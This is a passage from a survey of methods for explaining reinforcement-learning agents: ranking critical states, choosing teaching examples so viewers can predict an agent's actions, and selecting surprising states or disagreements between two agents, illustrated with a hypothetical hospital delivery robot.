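"How quickly" can be measured by the share of states restored or by the share of steps in which the agent acts for itself. Restoring the most frequently visited states looks efficient when measured by states, because a few common states cover most of a run. But the agent is then making nearly all of its own decisions again, so the same choice looks poor when measured by steps.

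Reward doesn't rise steadily either as the policy's decisions are restored in more states. Restoring the decision in one state may lead the agent to a crucial state where it still takes the default action. Pouget and colleagues therefore report, for each share of states restored, the best result that any policy reached with that share or less. They also take the best of their four formulas at each point, which makes the method look somewhat better than it would to a user who wants a single ranking and has to pick one formula.

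A successful pruned policy shows that the top-ranked decisions are nearly sufficient for the result. It doesn't show that seeing those decisions helps people understand the agent better, and Pouget and colleagues say that any strong claim about this would need a user study. They instead cite research on programmers, some of which suggests that programmers don't work through lists of suspicious statements in order. However, a large study found that such lists helped programmers significantly, even when the tool was mediocre.

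A summary that shows only the most important states can make a good agent hard to tell from a poor one, so it may be a poor way to choose between them. Pouget and colleagues compared a good CartPole agent, which averaged 200 points, with one that averaged 97 because they had stopped its training early. The two agents agreed on 80% of actions in the top 10% of states, as ranked for the good agent, and on about 64% over all states. The researchers suggest that agents learn to handle the most important states first, so the difference between a good agent and a poor one is mostly in lower-ranked states. CartPole is a very simple task, though, and the same may not hold elsewhere.

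### Measuring the size of the effect

A pass condition throws away information, since a run that narrowly fails counts the same as a disaster. McNamee and Chockler score a decision by the change in expected reward:

C(*s*, *a*) = V(the agent takes *a* in *s*) − E[V(the agent takes a random action in *s*)]

V is the expected reward of the whole run, and the agent follows its usual policy at every other step. If the delivery robot's Q-values are correct and later rewards count in full, C is 6.47 at the stairs, 2 at the junction and 0.13 in a corridor. Huang and colleagues' formula, the highest Q-value minus the mean, gives the same scores. But McNamee and Chockler estimate theirs from the results of runs, so a robot with wrong Q-values still gets the right scores.

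McNamee and Chockler tested the method on 20 MiniGrid mazes in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava. Policies pruned using its ranking did about as well as those pruned using the ranking from fault localization. McNamee and Chockler still prefer their method because they consider it more direct and easier to interpret. That seems fair, since a loss of 6.47 points of reward is easier to understand on its own than an Ochiai score of 0.73.

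### Decisions that matter together

Changing one decision at a time can overlook decisions that back each other up. Suppose the robot passes two turnings to the same ward. If it misses one, it loses nothing because it can take the other, but if it misses both, it arrives late. Testing single decisions would make both look unimportant. Small losses can also add up. A needless turn at each of the robot's 17 corridor steps would produce a total loss of about 3.4, more than the loss from a wrong turn at the junction.

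Fault localization partly allows for this, because it imposes the default in many states at once, but it still scores each state separately. Levin and Chockler (2023), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, doubt that a single state can be especially important in a complex environment, and they rank groups of states instead. They make two batches of runs. In the first, the agent takes the default action in most states, and they record the states where it kept its own action in runs that still succeeded. In the second, the agent takes the default in only a few states, and they record those states in runs that failed.

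They then treat each recorded set as a document and each state as a word. They use a weighting scheme from text search to give less weight to states that appear in nearly every set, and find groups of states with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding quantities that vary together. Finally, they let the agent make its own decisions in only one group at a time, use the default everywhere else, and rank the groups by the reward the agent earns.

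The results vary by game. In Krull, one version of the method needed fewer of the agent's own actions than any other ranking did. Levin and Chockler infer that Krull contains states that are neither common nor important individually but matter as a group. In Bowling, measured by the share of states restored, the groups beat fault localization, while visit frequency did about as well as the groups. In many other Atari games, the groups beat one of these two methods and lost to the other, and Levin and Chockler recommend trying several methods. A group is also harder to show to people because it contains a fixed proportion of all the states in the environment, which may be far more than five clips can hold.

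### Charging the agent for its decisions

*Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) builds a default policy into training by giving the agent one extra action, the lazy action, which hands the current step over to that policy. The agent receives a penalty η each time it chooses for itself instead. It therefore learns when to act as well as how, and the states where it takes control are the ones to report. The paper gives the example of Tetris, where the orientation of a falling piece doesn't matter until it reaches the floor.

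They prove that the best strategy is to take control exactly where

G(*s*) = max Q(*s*, *a*) − E[Q(*s*, *a*)] > η

with the average taken over the default policy's choices. They call G the lazy-gap. If the default is to act at random, G is once again the highest Q-value minus the mean. Taking the delivery robot's Q-values as they stand, a penalty of 3 would make it take control only at the stairs. A penalty of 1 would add the junction, and 0.15 would add the choice between ramp and lift. In reality the values would shift, because they would have to include future penalties and the effects of future random steps. But the penalty works like a budget: raising it shortens the list.

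Huang and colleagues train agents with a bonus for randomness, which has a similar aim, but the bonus applies in every state. A lazy agent with a random default instead acts entirely at random in some states and can act without any randomness in the rest.

Lazy training produces a new agent, so it does little to help a hospital understand the robot it already has. The new agent uses its own estimates to decide when to take control, so it too can misjudge the stakes. Jacq and colleagues also say that their method doesn't explain why an agent acts as it does.

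### Learned masks

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, leave the agent alone and train a second neural network, the mask, to interfere with it. At each step, the mask sees the current state and outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the agent's action goes ahead. If it outputs 1, a random action different from the agent's own replaces it. Training aims to minimize

|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

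where η now stands for expected total reward. A mask that never interfered would achieve this perfectly, so Cheng and colleagues also require it to interfere in at least a set share of steps. It has to find the steps where random actions do no harm, and the less likely it is to interfere in a state, the more important the state. In the game Pong, the trained mask interfered while the ball was flying toward the opponent and left the agent alone as the ball approached its own paddle.

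Over ten games, the masked agents' reward differed from the original agents' by 5.17% on average and by 14.98% at most. To compare explanations, Cheng and colleagues took the stretch of each run that a method rated most critical, forced the agent to act at random there, and measured how much the reward changed. StateMask ranked first in every game and at every stretch length tested. But the test favors StateMask, because the mask was trained with the same kind of random replacement.

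Cheng and colleagues credit their "value-max" baseline to Amir and Amir and to Huang and colleagues, but it ranks states by the reward the agent expects from them, whereas both of those groups rank states by gaps between actions. The lazy-gap is a fairer comparison because it is the same as Huang and colleagues' formula when the default is random. StateMask beat both baselines. When attackers disturbed the 10% of steps that each method rated highest, the Pong agent's win rate fell by about 85 points with StateMask and 36 with the lazy-gap. In StarCraft II, a harder game, the drops were closer, at 83 and 72 points.

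Cheng and colleagues also showed 41 people videos of an agent with the critical steps highlighted and asked which method's choice best matched their intuition. StateMask was chosen by 71% for a near-optimal agent and by 59% for a weaker one. People's intuition could be wrong, however, about which steps are critical to an agent's performance.

Because the mask is judged only by the total reward, it can miss critical steps, a limitation Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. If random actions gain three points at one step and lose three at another, the mask can interfere at both without changing the total, so neither step looks critical. Backup decisions are also a problem. If two turnings lead to the same ward, the mask can interfere at either one as long as it leaves the other alone, so which one it marks as important is arbitrary.

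Other methods avoid interfering with the agent. EDGE, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, fits a statistical model to recorded runs to relate their steps to the final reward. They report that it works poorly on long runs and needs a new model for each one. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) trains a network to predict an agent's total reward from video of a run, then uses masking to find the states on which the prediction depends. Such methods need only recordings, but they lose the main advantage of an outside test because they find what a predictor relies on. A predictor may rely on signs of success, such as a celebration at the end, that didn't help cause it.

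### Which default?

Every method that overrides actions needs a default to replace them with, and the choice of default affects the ranking. If the delivery robot's default is Continue, its own decisions make a difference at only two of its 20 steps, the junction and the stairs. If the default is to repeat the last action, they make a difference at four, because after each turn the robot also has to decide to stop turning. State abstraction can make this worse. If all corridor steps count as one state, the default applies to all of them or to none. A robot that repeats its last action at every corridor step will keep turning after the junction until the run ends, so "corridor" will rank among the most important states.

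Pouget and colleagues repeated most of their experiments with random actions as the default and judged that the choice did not affect their conclusions. They describe the difference as small in most games, at 10% or less, but their detailed figures support this less well. In 15 environments, pruned policies had recovered 90% of the original reward with the repeat-last-action default. With random actions, the share of steps in which the agent had to act for itself changed by ten points or less in seven of the 15. In Pong it rose from 42% to 96%, and in three games, including Q*bert, the pruned policies never recovered 90% of the reward. These figures measure only how far one can prune a policy, and two defaults that allow equal amounts of pruning could still rank different states highest.

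The best reply is that the default is part of the question. Pouget and colleagues imagine testing a car with "was there a crash?" as the condition and driving straight on as the default. The ranking then shows which decisions most affected whether the car crashed, compared with driving straight on. That question is clear and its answer is useful, but a different default would change the question. A summary therefore has to state its default, because a viewer who sees only the chosen clips can't tell what the agent's actions were better than.

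The default matters most when the agent is wrong. The misjudging robot drives straight over the top of the stairs. If the default is to repeat the last action, the robot still drives straight on, so replacing the decision changes nothing and the staircase looks unimportant. A random default would save the robot two times in three, but the Ochiai score is higher for states where the default leads to failure. If the default were used at the stairs in 20 of 100 runs, about seven of those 20 would fail, as would all of the other 80. The staircase would score about 0.17 and a harmless state about 0.42, so the fatal decision would rank near the bottom of the list.

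A tester can fix this by reading the list from both ends, or by ranking decisions by the size of their effect regardless of its sign. StateMask ranks by size, since its objective counts a gain in reward as a change just like a loss. Cheng and colleagues also tried a mask that only maximized reward, and found that it explained poorly trained agents less faithfully. Such a mask would replace the robot's fatal decision and so mark it as unimportant.

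### Runs that would never happen

With a mutation rate of 0.2 and 20 distinct states, only about 1% of runs are free of defaults, and the average run contains four. The ranking therefore describes a robot whose decisions are repeatedly overridden. A decision may look important only because an earlier default sent the robot to a part of the hospital it would never normally visit, and it had to recover.

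The scoring can be misleading there as well. The robot reaches the foot of the stairs only by falling, so every run that gets there has already failed. If 15 runs end up there and the robot takes the default in three of them, the foot of the stairs scores 3/√(15×3) ≈ 0.45, nearly twice as much as a corridor, although nothing the robot does there can save the delivery. A state that appears in only one run can even get the maximum score of 1 if the agent happened to take the default there and the run failed.

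Pouget and colleagues regard the unusual states as an advantage because they show how a policy behaves in unfamiliar parts of the environment. That is true for a safety inspector, but someone who wants to know what the robot normally does would be better served by McNamee and Chockler's score, which is computed by changing one decision and letting the policy make the rest. This score will miss decisions that matter only in combination.

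### The cost of testing

An outside test may need thousands of extra runs. On a machine with one graphics processor, Pouget and colleagues needed about ten minutes to rank the states of CartPole and between 21 and 36 minutes for each Atari game. That is little time compared with training an agent. The test takes longer when each run is slow, as with language-model agents, and rare situations need many runs. If the robot meets a certain hazard in 1% of runs, 5,000 runs with a mutation rate of 0.2 will test its decision there about ten times.

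A mask has to be trained separately for each agent. *MAGIC-MASK*, which extends the approach to teams of agents, lists heavy computation and limited exploration among the weaknesses of methods like StateMask. The extra training can be worth it if the results have a second use, as in *RICE* (2024), which uses StateMask's scores to help agents whose training has stalled.

Sending a real robot down a staircase 18 times to find out whether turning matters is impractical. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers in safety-critical fields usually have to build a simulator for training anyway and can use it for explanations too. This is reasonable for the developer but doesn't help a hospital that buys the finished robot. Any mistakes in the simulator will also affect the ranking. For example, if the simulated stairs are too gentle, driving over them will look harmless.

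Importance-driven testing, which Stefan Pranger and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a mathematical model of the environment to calculate how much the choice of action in each state could affect safety. It ranks the states by this effect and checks what the policy does in the highest-ranked ones first. The ranking doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs or on a default action, so the method would test the staircase early and expose the misjudging robot. However, the model must include the probability of every outcome, which is easy to write down for a grid maze but very hard for a busy hospital.

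## Selecting examples that let a viewer predict the rest

Suppose a hospital manager has time to look at only two of the delivery robot's decisions. A summary chosen by the highest-minus-lowest measure would show her the top of the stairs and the junction, and the robot turns at both. From these alone, she might expect it to turn everywhere, which would be right for only two of its 20 steps. A single example of the robot driving straight along a corridor would let her predict 17 steps. Adding the stairs would raise that to 18, or 19 if she guessed that the robot also drives straight at the ramp. A short summary would leave out the corridor because it ranks last on the highest-minus-lowest measure.

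Some researchers choose the examples that best help a viewer predict actions she hasn't seen. People who work with an agent need to make such predictions because they mostly meet situations that no summary covered. Prediction is also easier to test than a ranking by importance, because researchers can ask viewers what the agent will do in new states. Choosing examples this way avoids repetition, since a second clip of the same staircase teaches the viewer nothing new. It can also allow for what a viewer already knows, for example by leaving out the corridor clip if the manager already assumes that robots drive straight along corridors.

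Machine teaching means choosing examples to teach a particular learner a particular piece of knowledge. Ideally, the teacher would ask the viewer after each example what she now expects the agent to do. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Robust Summarization of Agent Policies*, point out that questioning people at every step is hard, so the methods use a computational model of the viewer instead. The quality of the examples then depends on how well the model matches the viewer.

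### Teaching a car's objective

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) made the first detailed attempt in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, a year before the same lead author's work on critical states. They reasoned that because a robot acts to maximize its reward, a person who understands the trade-offs in that reward can predict what the robot will do in situations she has never seen, even if she can't write the reward down. In their driving simulator, the reward was a weighted sum of features such as closeness to another car, acceleration and turning. They assumed that the viewer knows which features matter but not their weights, θ. Inferring the weights from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from rewards to behavior.

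The model viewer starts with a belief P(θ) about each possible set of weights and updates it after every scene:

P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ)

Here ξ₁ is the path the car takes in the first scene, and P(ξ₁ | θ) is how likely the viewer thinks that path would be if the weights were θ. The ∝ means the beliefs are then rescaled to add up to 1. The system has the true weights, θ*. It repeatedly adds the scene that most increases the viewer's belief in θ*, given the scenes already chosen, and stops at ten scenes or when no further scene would increase that belief.

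The delivery robot shows how this differs from ranking by importance. Suppose the manager thinks the designers were equally likely to have rewarded speed or a smooth ride. Either reward would send the robot straight along a corridor, so watching it there leaves her belief in each at 0.5. She thinks a robot rewarded for speed would choose the ramp over the lift nine times in ten, and one rewarded for a smooth ride three times in ten. When she sees it take the ramp, her belief in speed rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. The ramp is therefore the better example for her, even though the robot's choice there matters little.

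### Exact and approximate viewers

A viewer who reasons exactly sets P(ξ | θ) to 1 if the path ξ is the best one under the weights θ and to 0 otherwise, so each scene eliminates every set of weights that would have produced a different path. Huang and colleagues had 21,216 scenes to choose from, and one was enough for this viewer, because every wrong candidate for θ would have made the car drive at least slightly differently in that scene.

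People can't see such slight differences, so the researchers tried models that allow for this. Some models eliminate a candidate only if its best path is further than a set distance from the path the car took. Others never eliminate a candidate but make it less likely as that distance *d* grows, in proportion to e^(−λ*d*), where λ sets how fast the probability falls. The distance could be the difference in reward, the average physical distance between the two paths, or whether both followed the same strategy, such as merging in front of another car.

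The experiment had 191 online participants, and the results include only the 161 who could say afterwards what the car's two possible goals had been. Each person watched the scenes chosen for one model of the viewer, then saw six new scenes and picked the car's path from four options. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7, and that rating was added to their score if the answer was correct and subtracted if it was wrong.

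The best model used physical distance and eliminated candidates outright. People taught with it scored significantly higher than people taught for exact inference (p = 0.025), but most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one. The researchers picked this model from five distinct ones after seeing the scores, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests. The number of scenes shown had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.03), so showing more scenes doesn't seem to explain the difference.

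A tougher baseline was eight scenes chosen at random, which imitates a passenger watching whatever the car happens to do. People scored higher with the best model's scenes than with the random ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The single scene chosen for an exact reasoner seemed to teach people less than the random ones did.

### Why coverage mattered

Three kinds of scene involved another car, and in each the simulated car had two strategies. It could merge in front of another car or behind it, follow a car ahead or overtake it, and escape a tailgater by changing lanes or speeding up. People scored well on strategies they had seen. But if they had seen only one of the two strategies in a scene, they scored worse on the other than if they had seen neither, because they tended to think the car always did the same thing.

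This would not happen to a viewer who inferred the weights the car gives to safety and speed. She could work out that a car that merges behind in one scene will merge in front in another. The real viewers seem to have learned something more like a habit for each kind of scene.

Huang and colleagues therefore had the system add scenes showing strategies that the viewer had not yet seen, once further scenes would hardly increase belief in the true weights. In a follow-up with 53 people, this combination did significantly better than the eight random scenes (p = 0.049), while randomly chosen scenes that covered every strategy did not (p = 0.159). The first result is borderline, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not correct it for testing several hypotheses. They suggest that people may partly learn the policy directly, without first inferring the objective.

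### Two models of the viewer

Lage and colleagues took up that suggestion and wrote the problem so that any model of the viewer can be plugged in. Choose the set *T* of *k* state-action pairs that maximizes

ρ(π̂(*T*, *M*), π*)

where π* is the agent's real policy, *M* is the model of the viewer, π̂(*T*, *M*) is the policy that such a viewer would reconstruct from *T*, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

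They compared two versions of *M*. The first infers the agent's goals by finding rewards that would explain the examples, then plans as the agent would. To choose examples for it, an algorithm turns each of the agent's choices into a constraint that the action taken must be worth at least as much as the alternatives, and looks for the fewest runs that cover all the constraints. The second version uses a form of imitation learning. It doesn't infer goals, but predicts that the agent will do whatever it did in the most similar states. To choose examples for this version, the algorithm repeatedly adds the state-action pair that leaves the fewest wrong predictions elsewhere.

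In simulations, each model stood in for the viewer and learned from summaries made for itself and for the other model. The tasks were a grid of colored tiles worth between −100 and 100, a small version of Pac-Man, and a simulated HIV patient with six blood measurements and two drugs that the agent could give or withhold. Each model nearly always predicted best from the summary made for it. In the two exceptions, the matched summary was about as good as the mismatched one or was better on only one of the two quality measures. Copying gave more accurate predictions for Pac-Man and HIV, and inferring goals was more accurate for the grid.

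In the human study, 147 participants each saw one summary and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The table shows the share they got right and the scores of the two simulated viewers on the same states.

| Task and summary | Copying model | Goal-inferring model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, made for copying | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| HIV, made for inferring goals | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
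| Grid, made for copying | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Grid, made for inferring goals | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Guessing would score 0.25 in the HIV task and 0.20 in the grid.

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described copying similar cases and only one described inferring a goal. People did significantly better with the summary made for copying, as the theory predicts. But the goal-based summary consisted of four runs of three consecutive states, which probably gave viewers less variety than 12 separately chosen states. The nine test states also magnified the difference. Over all the states outside the summary, the copying model scored 0.89 with the summary made for copying and 0.76 with the goal-based one, a much smaller gap than the one in the table.

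The grid results fit the theory less well. Of the grid participants, 27% described inferring goals, 15% described copying, and the rest were too vague to classify. The choice of summary moved the goal-inferring model's score from 0.22 to 1.00, but it made no significant difference to people's scores, even among those who said they had inferred goals. People who described inferring goals averaged 0.66, compared with 0.27 for those who described copying, so how viewers reasoned mattered far more than which summary they saw.

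People also did much worse than a simulated viewer with a matching summary, partly because they noticed different things. Some participants thought the agent in the grid was heading for the center of the screen, although the instructions said that it chose its moves only by tile color. In the HIV task, some compared the shapes of the bar charts that displayed the blood measurements. Even if viewers do predict by copying what the agent did in similar cases, a teaching system can choose poor examples if its measure of similarity differs from theirs.

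### Lessons that respond to the learner

Later researchers have mostly kept the goal-inferring viewer and tried to keep track of what she believes as the lesson goes on. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a delivery robot that dislikes mud. In the first scene, it takes two extra actions to go round a patch of mud. The viewer can compare this with the direct path she might have expected:

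*w* · (μ_robot − μ_expected) ≥ 0

Here *w* is the list of reward weights, and each μ counts how often a feature occurs along a path. The robot's path has two more actions and one fewer mud crossing than the alternative, so 2*w*_action − *w*_mud ≥ 0. Since both weights are negative, the penalty for mud must be at least twice the penalty for an action. From this scene alone, the viewer may think the robot always avoids mud. In a second scene, going around the mud would take four extra actions, and the robot drives through it. The penalty for mud is therefore at most four times the penalty for an action. The true value is three times.

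The system samples beliefs that the viewer might hold at each point, works out what each would lead her to expect, and picks the demonstration that rules out the most beliefs. Lee, Admoni and Simmons tested this on 216 people in three grid tasks, against an earlier method that considered only one-step departures from the robot's path. On the hardest tests, people taught with the new method got 44% right, compared with 37% for the others. On the easiest tests they did worse, getting 83% right while the others got 90%. Overall, the difference was not significant. The researchers suspect that the first few demonstrations were too far from what people expected.

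The model of the viewer was useful for predicting which tests people would find hard. It gave a test a higher difficulty rating when fewer of the viewer's likely beliefs would lead to the right answer. People correctly answered 86% of the tests rated low in difficulty, 71% of those rated medium and 40% of those rated high.

*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024), by the same group, adds tests during the lesson. The system represents the learner's possible beliefs as a set of candidate reward weights. Each demonstration or test answer lowers the probability of the candidates that conflict with it. Learners who make a mistake see the right answer, then another demonstration aimed at the misunderstanding, then further tests until they answer correctly.

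The study had 206 participants and measured regret, which is how much less reward a person's predicted path earns than the robot's best path. Average regret was 0.24 with the full method and 0.42 with a fixed set of demonstrations, a reduction of 43%. Both groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests, so the benefit didn't come from longer lessons. Most of the benefit came from the harder of the two tasks. A version that corrected mistakes but gave no extra demonstrations averaged 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two.

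This is the best evidence that teaching can improve prediction, but the median lesson in the harder task took 22 demonstrations and tests to convey three reward weights. Participants also already knew which features mattered, and a real car's reward may have many more features, some of them hard to name. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ significantly between groups, so a designer who relied on such ratings would have missed the improvement.

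Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, question the viewer before choosing examples, to find out which of a few dozen candidate policies she has in mind. With simulated users, about three quizzes of four questions each were enough for an acceptable estimate. Identifying the policy was harder with real people. The researchers told 33 participants in words what a robot was trying to do, then tried to identify the corresponding policy from their answers. They succeeded for 12 people in a rescue task and for only two in a navigation task, although for many others they found a nearly identical policy.

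The method may not have caused some of those failures, since many participants' answers did not match what they had been told. In the navigation task, they predicted only about six of 12 actions correctly. Knowing an agent's objective in words is evidently not enough to predict its actions, which supports using examples. In a second study, people who received personalized examples scored higher than those who received generic ones, but with only 15 people in each group, this is weak evidence.

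Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, used another classroom technique. Some learners had to correct a wrong path and explain the error, some explained their own predictions, and the rest only made predictions. With 39 participants, the study found no significant differences between the three conditions, either immediately or about a day later.

The written explanations are more informative about how people learn. Of the 25 participants who gave them, 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and costs and only two mainly copied earlier demonstrations, nearly the reverse of the result in the HIV task. The difference makes sense because people can plan a route across a small grid but can't easily plan a course of treatment when they don't know what the drugs do. Narayan's lessons were also designed to teach trade-offs between rewards, which may have encouraged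 participants to think in those terms. Designers therefore can't use one model of the viewer for every task.

### Which states should a viewer be able to predict?

Counting correct predictions gives a mistake in a corridor the same weight as a mistake at the top of the stairs. If the hospital manager sees only the corridor example and expects the robot to go straight everywhere, she predicts 18 of the 20 steps correctly, but one of her two mistakes is expecting it to drive down the stairs.

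Lage and colleagues measured both accuracy and how much reward an agent would lose by following the reconstructed policy. Choosing examples by lost reward instead of accuracy can reverse the choice. According to the robot's Q-values, going straight on everywhere would lose 3 at the junction and 19.2 at the stairs, or 22.2 in total. A viewer who saw only the junction and expected the robot to turn left everywhere would be right about just one step, but none of her mistakes would be dangerous. A robot that followed her prediction would lose only 3.7, assuming that it got back on course after each needless turn.

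Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, object to plain prediction for a similar reason. They consider a person who can temporarily take over from an agent, such as a self-driving car that sometimes changes lanes for no reason on an empty road. Because such roads are common, a summary designed for prediction would include examples of these lane changes, even though they affect neither safety nor journey time. The person would benefit more from seeing situations in which she might need to intervene.

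Their own experiment nevertheless scored summaries by prediction. They trained a classifier on each candidate summary to imitate the agent, then measured how well it predicted the agent's actions in other runs. The agent drove well in three lanes of a simulated highway and badly in the leftmost one. After watching a summary of five episodes, 160 people compared pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take control. Those who saw a high-scoring summary made better choices than those who saw a low-scoring one (p = 0.02).

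Examples chosen for prediction thus helped people with the task for which Menkes and colleagues had doubted that prediction was the right aim. But the study compared summaries that were good and bad by the same criterion, so it doesn't show whether states with large differences in Q-values would have helped people more. An earlier pilot suggests that viewers don't weigh examples as the classifier does. When a summary contained a collision, people tended to match it with an agent that collided, regardless of that agent's speed or lane changes.

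## Selecting what the viewer does not expect or asks about

A two-clip summary ranked by Q-values would leave out the delivery robot's decision to take the ramp, because the lift's Q-value is only 0.1 lower. If we tested the decision by sending the robot to the lift instead, the result would barely change. But a nurse who has worked for years with robots that take the lift would want to hear about the ramp before anything else on the route.

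Her case suggests that a state is worth reporting only relative to what some viewer expects, asks or has to decide. The best argument for this view is that a ranking by Q-values already depends on the designers' purposes. The figure of 0.1 measures only the consequences they put in the reward, which are deliveries, delays and falls. If patients relearn to walk on that ramp, the robot may get in their way, and no Q-value will reflect it. Replacement tests are no more neutral, since the tester has to choose a default action and a pass condition.

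One might object to the view that a decision's importance depends on the viewer, since a robot falling downstairs matters whoever is watching. Defenders can reply that the fall matters because nearly everyone in a hospital wants to avoid it, so its importance still depends on what viewers want. They can add that a clip of the robot at the staircase isn't worth showing to someone who has watched it turn there a hundred times.

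### How people choose one cause from many

Investigators explain a plane crash by citing a broken part or a pilot's error, not gravity, although the plane would not have crashed without gravity either. *Causes versus enabling conditions* (Cheng and Novick, 1991) uses this example to show that being necessary for an outcome doesn't distinguish a cause from a background condition. What does distinguish them is a question philosophers call the problem of causal selection, also the title of Germund Hesslow's chapter in Hilton's (1988) collection *Contemporary science and natural explanation*.

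One answer is that people cite whatever departs from what is normal. The legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, whom Cheng and Novick discuss, point out that oxygen is usually just a background condition of a fire, but its presence could well be the cause in a laboratory that takes care to exclude it. "Normal" can mean either usual or proper, so a factor can also stand out because it breaks a rule.

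Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, proposed that people explain an event by picking the necessary condition that is abnormal and that distinguishes the event from a contrast case, called the foil. According to Mandel (2003), foils arise when a surprising outcome keeps people's attention on the outcome they expected, which prompts them to ask why.

Changing the foil can change the answer even when the event stays the same. Hilton (1991) gives the example of someone who asks why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan in 1945 rather than on North Korea in 1951. A good answer might be that in 1945 the United States did not fear nuclear retaliation from its enemy's allies. That would be a poor answer to someone who asked why the United States used the bomb instead of invading Japan.

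Another account appeals to conversation. People mention what they think the questioner doesn't know, so they leave gravity out for an adult but might include it for a child. Hesslow, and Cheng and Novick themselves, instead compare the event with a set of other cases. Cheng and Novick score a factor by how much more likely the effect is with it than without it:

P(effect | factor present) − P(effect | factor absent)

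They compute both probabilities over a focal set, the cases that the context brings to mind. Gravity is present in every flight the investigators consider, so it can't account for any difference among them.

These accounts give the same result for the nurse and the ramp but can differ for other viewers. Suppose the robot has taken the ramp every day for a year, against a hospital rule that robots use the lift. A summary of unusual behavior would omit the ramp, and a summary of improper behavior would include it. A summary of things the viewer doesn't know would include it for a visiting inspector but not for the nurses who see it daily. A designer who wants to report "abnormal" decisions has to choose among these meanings.

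Philosophers also disagree about how far selection depends on the audience. Schweder argues that it depends on the whole exchange of question and answer, including what both people believe. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, thinks a trade-off between abstraction and stability can provide a principled basis for selection. If she is right, some decisions may belong in an explanation no matter who asks for it. Hart and Honoré take a middle position, that selection varies with context but does so systematically. That would be enough for many practical purposes. For example, nurses on the same ward probably share a sense of what is normal, so one summary could serve them all.

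### A score for surprise

The simplest way to turn expectation into a ranking is to score each state by

−log P(*a* | *s*)

where *a* is the action the agent takes in state *s* and P is the probability that the viewer gave it beforehand. Suppose the nurse thought the robot had a one in ten chance of taking the ramp and was 95% sure of its action everywhere else. The ramp scores 2.3 and every other step 0.05, so the ramp comes first by a wide margin.

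Ranking decisions by surprise also exposes the robot that misjudges the staircase. The nurse was 95% sure it would turn right, so she gave driving straight on at most a 5% chance. The decision to drive straight on therefore scores at least 3.0 and goes to the top of the list, whatever the robot's Q-values are.

The score cannot rank steps for a complete newcomer. If someone thinks all three actions are equally likely everywhere, every step scores 1.10, and the corridor ranks the same as the stairs. Selecting by surprise also differs from the teaching methods, which prefer examples that correct many predictions at once. The nurse may learn nothing about the rest of the route from her clip of the ramp.

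Designers rarely know P in practice, so the methods below replace it with a second agent, the agent's own history, a computer model of the viewer, or a question from the viewer.

### Where two agents disagree

*I Don't Think So* presents DISAGREEMENTS, a method for people choosing between two agents. Separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries may not help them, because the agents may act alike in the most important states, as Pouget and colleagues' CartPole agents mostly did. If the summaries show different states, viewers also can't see what the other agent would have done in each.

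The algorithm runs one agent, the Leader, in a simulator and checks at every step what the other, the Disagreer, would do. When their actions differ, it lets the Disagreer take control for *h* steps and records the result. It then returns to the point of disagreement and follows the Leader until the next one. The agents swap roles after a set number of runs (ten in the study) because the Leader determines which situations come up.

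This can produce far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the algorithm ranks them. It first puts the two agents' Q-values on a common scale:

Q′ = (Q − min Q) / (max Q − min Q)

The value V of a state is the sum of the two agents' highest rescaled Q-values there. The importance of a disagreement is then

|V(*s*_L) − V(*s*_D)|

where *s*_L and *s*_D are the states that the Leader and the Disagreer have reached *h* steps after parting. The score is high when both agents rate one of these states as good and the other as bad. Scoring the first step alone could exaggerate trivial differences. For example, each of two cars might rate the other's way of overtaking as a mistake, although both soon end up in the same place.

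The summary keeps the five highest-scoring disagreements. It leaves out clips that overlap too much and clips in which the agents are back in the same state just before the end.

This ranking would not serve the nurse well. Suppose the algorithm compares her robot with an older one that takes the lift. If both robots reach the upper floor before a clip ends, the algorithm discards the clip. If the clip ends with one robot on the ramp and the other in the lift, it gets a low score because the two places are about equally valuable. The algorithm still selects clips by the robots' values, even though the older robot supplies her foil.

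The researchers tested the method with 74 people who watched agents play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The three agents averaged about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. Participants saw either two HIGHLIGHTS videos, one for each agent, or two disagreement videos, and chose the better player from each pair. The disagreement videos led to significantly more correct choices for all three pairs (p ≈ 0.00002 for both pairs that included the best agent and p ≈ 0.018 for the other). Many people who saw HIGHLIGHTS thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed it hopping back and forth between logs.

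The benefit may not come entirely from the choice of states. Disagreement videos showed both agents on screen together, and each agent appeared in ten clips instead of five. A fairer test would show both agents side by side in states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS.

In a second study, 45 people watched simulated cars and judged which of two showed more of a certain trait, such as keeping its distance. For one pair of cars, summaries of disagreements led to better answers than HIGHLIGHTS summaries (p = 0.014). The researchers attribute most of that difference to chance, because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. For the other pair, disagreement summaries did somewhat worse on one question, though not significantly. Participants had no clear preference between the methods. Disagreements show where two agents differ, so they are good evidence of which agent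 is better but weaker evidence of how either usually behaves.

### Interestingness elements

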